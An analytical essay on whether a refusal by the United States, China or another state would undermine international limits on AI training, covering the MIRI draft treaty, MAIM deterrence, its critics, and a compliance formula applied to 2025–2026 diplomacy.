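On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", though it offered to work with individual countries.

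These statements object to international bodies, and two governments could agree on a limit without creating one, but somebody would have to carry out the inspections. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a White House official said Washington would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies, which goes further than declining to take part.

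China has generally wanted international bodies to do more, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It objected to a slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for one. Asked about it, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* describes his reply as pushback against calls to slow AI down.

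The spokesman did not go that far, since he rejected no particular limit. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China so that America would stay ahead, which gave Beijing a reason to object regardless of its view of a slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute. China has rejected a slowdown on American terms, but it is unknown how it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

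Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. They set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

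Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). A day later Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

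Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation, but that this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. Even if implemented, the understanding would not limit AI training.

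On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a wider agreement, a compact on AI that he wants the G20 to adopt when he hosts its summit in November 2027. He wants it to cover human control, openness about risks, independent assessment of developers and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He did not propose a cap on training. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* points out, in its account of a Politico report, that he would need the approval of both the United States and China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

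### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit whose researchers think AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone can build it safely, which they think may take decades.

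The proposal sets two limits on the size of a training run. It would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The last column of the table below shows how long 16 of these chips would take to reach each limit at the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
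| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they chose a cautious limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. People could continue to use existing models.

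Governments would first have to find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would also track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored data centres until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report what a chip is doing. Certain AI research would also become illegal, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute.

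A low limit on training compute is safer if everyone obeys it but harder to enforce against a power that refuses. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a hundred days takes about 290 H100s, far too few for a satellite to spot. Twenty owners with 16 chips each could finish the same run in about 90 days if they found a way to train one model across separate sites. By the end of 2027, China is forecast to have enough chips of non-American design for more than 10,000 such runs at once.

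Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that neither the United States nor China refuses. The two countries would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council, and each could check on the other independently. Scher and colleagues expect almost all other states to follow. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could turn to sanctions if that failed. It would also control exports of chips and of the materials and machines used to make them.

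They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. The six-month figure depends on the size of the American lead, which Trump put at a year or more in September 2026. On either estimate of the lead, an American halt would have little time to achieve anything if China refused to stop.

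### Article XII

Article 12 of the agreement covers "protective actions". A state with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, may take necessary and proportionate steps to stop them, even in countries that never signed. Except in an emergency, the state should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military force.

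The article also requires the state to say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and forbids it from using the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

Like the snapback procedure for Iran, this avoids the veto because one state can act without a vote. The public conditions for stopping should also make the assurance more believable, which lowers r in the compliance formula.

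A refusing power has not signed the treaty or promised to refrain from retaliation, so the treaty's article against retaliation offers least protection where an attack would be most dangerous. The legal case for attacking a non-party is also weak. A treaty cannot bind a state that rejects it, and the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Supporters would have to argue that a training run is enough like an imminent attack to justify force, and many governments would dispute that even if they feared the result of the training.

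### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A different proposal relies on sabotage from the start and needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no major power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. It would interfere with the rival's project first, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Since each side knows this, both should be deterred from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already roughly describes the great powers' position.

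MAIM would work even if a major power refused to cooperate, because each rival acts on its own. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM is meant to keep the rival from succeeding at all. In the formula, sabotage mainly raises q, the chance of stopping the act, while sanctions work through the expected penalty.

Critics have found four main weaknesses in MAIM. David Abecassis, who helped draft the agreement above, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a clear line, which MAIM lacks. AI systems improve gradually, so a government may not know which step would provoke an attack.

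The second is observability, which Jason Ross Arnold raises in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A rival can see a large data centre but not an advance in training methods. Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 2 of every 100 large training runs are dangerous, and an intelligence service spots 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag about 11 of every 100 runs, of which one or two would be dangerous. A government that attacked every flagged run would hit the wrong project about six times out of seven.

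Sabotage may also achieve little. A developer who keeps copies of its code and partly trained models can start again elsewhere, perhaps after weeks or months. The saboteur then has to succeed repeatedly against a rival that has improved its defences. The last objection is that strikes on another great power's AI projects could start a wider war, as researchers at RAND, an American think tank, warned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

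Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They draw the line at AI systems that improve their successors by doing AI research without people, and say governments could make that line clearer by talking to each other. They think the alternatives to deterrence are worse, and that deterrence can work despite some vagueness because a government that cannot rule out sabotage has reason to be careful.

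The reply helps most with the first objection, but developers may still approach full automation gradually. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If companies automate a little more of the work each month, a rival has no obvious time to act. Vagueness might make a cautious government more careful, but a confident one might decide it can go a little further.

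MAIM is probably most credible between the United States and China, which can do each other serious harm. A smaller state could hardly threaten either of them this way. If one power declares that it will defend a data centre on its own soil, the other has to make the dangerous first move, as a navy does when it tries to stop a tanker that already has an escort.

### Whether fear can replace enforcement

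*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, disputes the assumption behind all these schemes that states want superintelligence and somebody has to stop them. Katzke and Futerman write that people who favour a race usually assume superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If that is true, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose might start a war, developers in a hurry might lose control of what they build, and a winning government or company could gain enough power to end democracy at home. States should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

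If they are right, the two sides face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and cheats only out of fear that the other will cheat first. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, the two sides need evidence about each other more than they need punishment.

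In the compliance formula, fear of disaster lowers B, the target's gain from defiance. Suppose the target values a successful training run at 200 and a disaster at −1,000. (These numbers, like the others below, are made up.) If it thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, the run is worth 80 on average, which is 180 from the likely success minus 100 for the possible disaster. At 20%, the run is worth −40, and the target would hold back without any threat. The break-even chance of disaster is just under 17%.

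Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. A leader who accepted that figure and shared the values in this example would still go ahead unless a threat held them back.

Fear also restrains the target less if it expects someone else to build the system anyway. Suppose the target puts the risk at 20%, so it would rather hold back if everyone else does. If a refusing power goes ahead, however, keeping up is worth 100 to the target. Without a threat, the target will then hold back only if it thinks the chance of the refusing power going ahead is below about 29%. At 50%, its own run is worth 30. A public refusal can therefore undo the restraint that fear produces, even in a state that the refusing power does not supply.

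The leaders' statements partly support the argument. In November 2026, Trump said of the technology that "it may be too super", which sounds like the concern Katzke and Futerman expect. Two months earlier, he had said "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who thinks his own country would handle the technology more safely than its rival can hold both views, and would race out of fear.

### Whether worried leaders would enforce a limit

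Barnett (2026) makes the second argument, about the enforcers, in *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One way is that nobody punishes violations. He considers this less of a problem than it seems, because leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to carry out threats against others.

That seems right for measures that do the enforcing country little harm, such as refusing to sell chips. It is less convincing for riskier ones, because enforcement can then do the country more harm than restraining its own developers would. Suppose a disaster would again do 1,000 units of harm, and restraining domestic developers would do 20. Restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 2 percentage points. Bombing a nuclear-armed power's data centre might carry a 10% chance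 of a war that would do 800 units of harm, or 80 in expectation. If the attack has an even chance of stopping the training run, it makes sense only when the run carries at least a 16% chance of disaster. A leader who thinks domestic development and the foreign run each carry a 10% chance of disaster would restrain developers at home and leave the foreign data centre alone.

A government may also support a limit for reasons other than fear. A government that is behind in AI gives up little by agreeing to a halt and gains if the leader stops, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would risk to enforce the rule. Britain supported the embargo on Rhodesia for years but would not confront South Africa over oil.

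Leaders may also become worried enough only after a frightening incident, when a dangerous model already exists. Barnett himself says that restraint would be much harder by then. If Washington and Beijing were both as worried as his argument requires, neither would be refusing. The argument therefore has to work when only one of them is worried, which is also when enforcement is most burdensome.

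### How a training limit differs from other sanctions

A trade embargo can succeed even if some goods get through. The sanctions on Rhodesia would have been a great success if they had stopped all but 5% of its trade. But limits on AI training may fail if even one attempt to train a dangerous system succeeds. If enforcers have a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only about a 60% chance of stopping ten in a row.

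Training can also finish before sanctions take full effect. If their cost builds up evenly over ten months, a hundred-day training run ends when the target has felt about a third of it. The threat can still deter a government that thinks about the later costs, unless that government expects the finished system to help it escape them.

Once training is over, the sender has little left to demand. Barnett explains that nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy of a model has been deleted. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and training itself leaves copies on many machines. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. By contrast, inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and ship it abroad.

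If the sender can never be sure that the target has complied, the target has reason to expect punishment to continue whatever it does, which damages the sender's assurance that compliance will end it. The sender could help by demanding something that inspectors can see, such as switching off the data centre, and promising to lift the sanctions in return, but it would have to accept that a copy of the model might survive.

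A refusing power can also do harm without a banned training run, by letting its researchers publish better methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The earlier table of shrinking training runs uses the slowest of these rates. At the fastest rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would come under the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a year. Every developer could use the published methods, including those in countries that enforce the limit.

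In most of the earlier episodes, the refusing power sheltered another country. South Africa traded with Rhodesia, and China bought oil from Iran. The United States and China have most of the AI data centres and leading developers, so either could itself be the violator. The enforcers would then need to hurt or obstruct a major power directly.

### Four refusals

The compliance formula gives a rough comparison of these cases. For a third state considering a banned run, the threat works if (1 − q)B ≤ (p − r)(1 − L)K, where q is the chance that enforcers stop the run. The table keeps K at 100 and r at 0.1. The other numbers are guesses based on who controls the supply of chips. The last column shows how likely the target would have to think a disaster is before it held back, using the same values of 200 and 1,000 and assuming nobody else goes ahead.

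| Who refuses | p | L | q | Largest gain the threat can outweigh | Fear needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 315 | None |
| A smaller chip-producing state | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 210 | None |
| China | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 72 | 11% |
| United States | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 16% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 17% |

The order matters more than the figures. With no threat at all, the target would hold back at just under 17%, so if the United States refuses to enforce the limits, fear is almost the only thing restraining the target. If China refuses, the threat still has some deterrent effect.

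An American refusal would remove most of the means of enforcement. The remaining enforcers would also have to persuade countries that are moving closer to Washington. In November 2026, according to VOA, Japan, South Korea and seven other partners signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It commits them to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, so it would be odd for them to then join a campaign against American developers.

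The most likely violator in this case is an American company. China could withhold rare earths and other minerals, but Washington could respond with its own controls, and each would expect the other to give way first. Suppose America would lose 50 without the minerals, p is 0.5 and r is 0.1. The threat could then outweigh a gain of up to 20, far below the 200 in the example. If American leaders were racing mainly because they expected China to race, China might do better by offering verified limits on its own training.

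Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, has described a tabletop exercise in which China sought a halt without American support. Participants in such exercises act out the decisions of governments and companies. This was one informal game, and the players had none of the interests or information of real officials. It does show that people who follow the subject can imagine China as the country making the threats, although most proposals treat it as the country that others have to restrain.

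If China refused, the enforcers would still control nearly every chokepoint outside China. They could keep most third states from getting enough chips, though China could sell some of its own and offer computing time in its data centres. They could also slow China but not stop it, and their leverage may weaken further. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could legally buy because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were many years behind.

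China could also punish firms that help the enforcers. Sky News Arabia reports that on 30 November 2026 the US government warned companies they might lose their assets under Chinese regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls. A firm with factories in China would have to weigh what it could lose there against what it could lose in the United States, much as banks did over Iran.

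When both powers refuse, only the middle powers are left to enforce the limits. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could still halt the supply of new chips, but they would be defying their largest customers, and the chips already installed, mostly in the two countries that had refused, would keep running. An agreement like Burnham's could still give governments common standards and reports of accidents. These might increase the fear of disaster, which would be nearly the only remaining restraint on the two powers.

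A refusal by one smaller producer does the least damage if the United States and China both support the limit. Other suppliers could partly make up for the refusal, and the two powers could threaten penalties that no small economy could bear. Leakage would be a minor concern because few states could replace either market.

Even a temporary refusal is dangerous because it gives buyers time to stock up, as Chinese firms did before the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect. A state that refused for a year and then gave in could let through enough chips for many training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the enforcers would have to find those chips afterwards.
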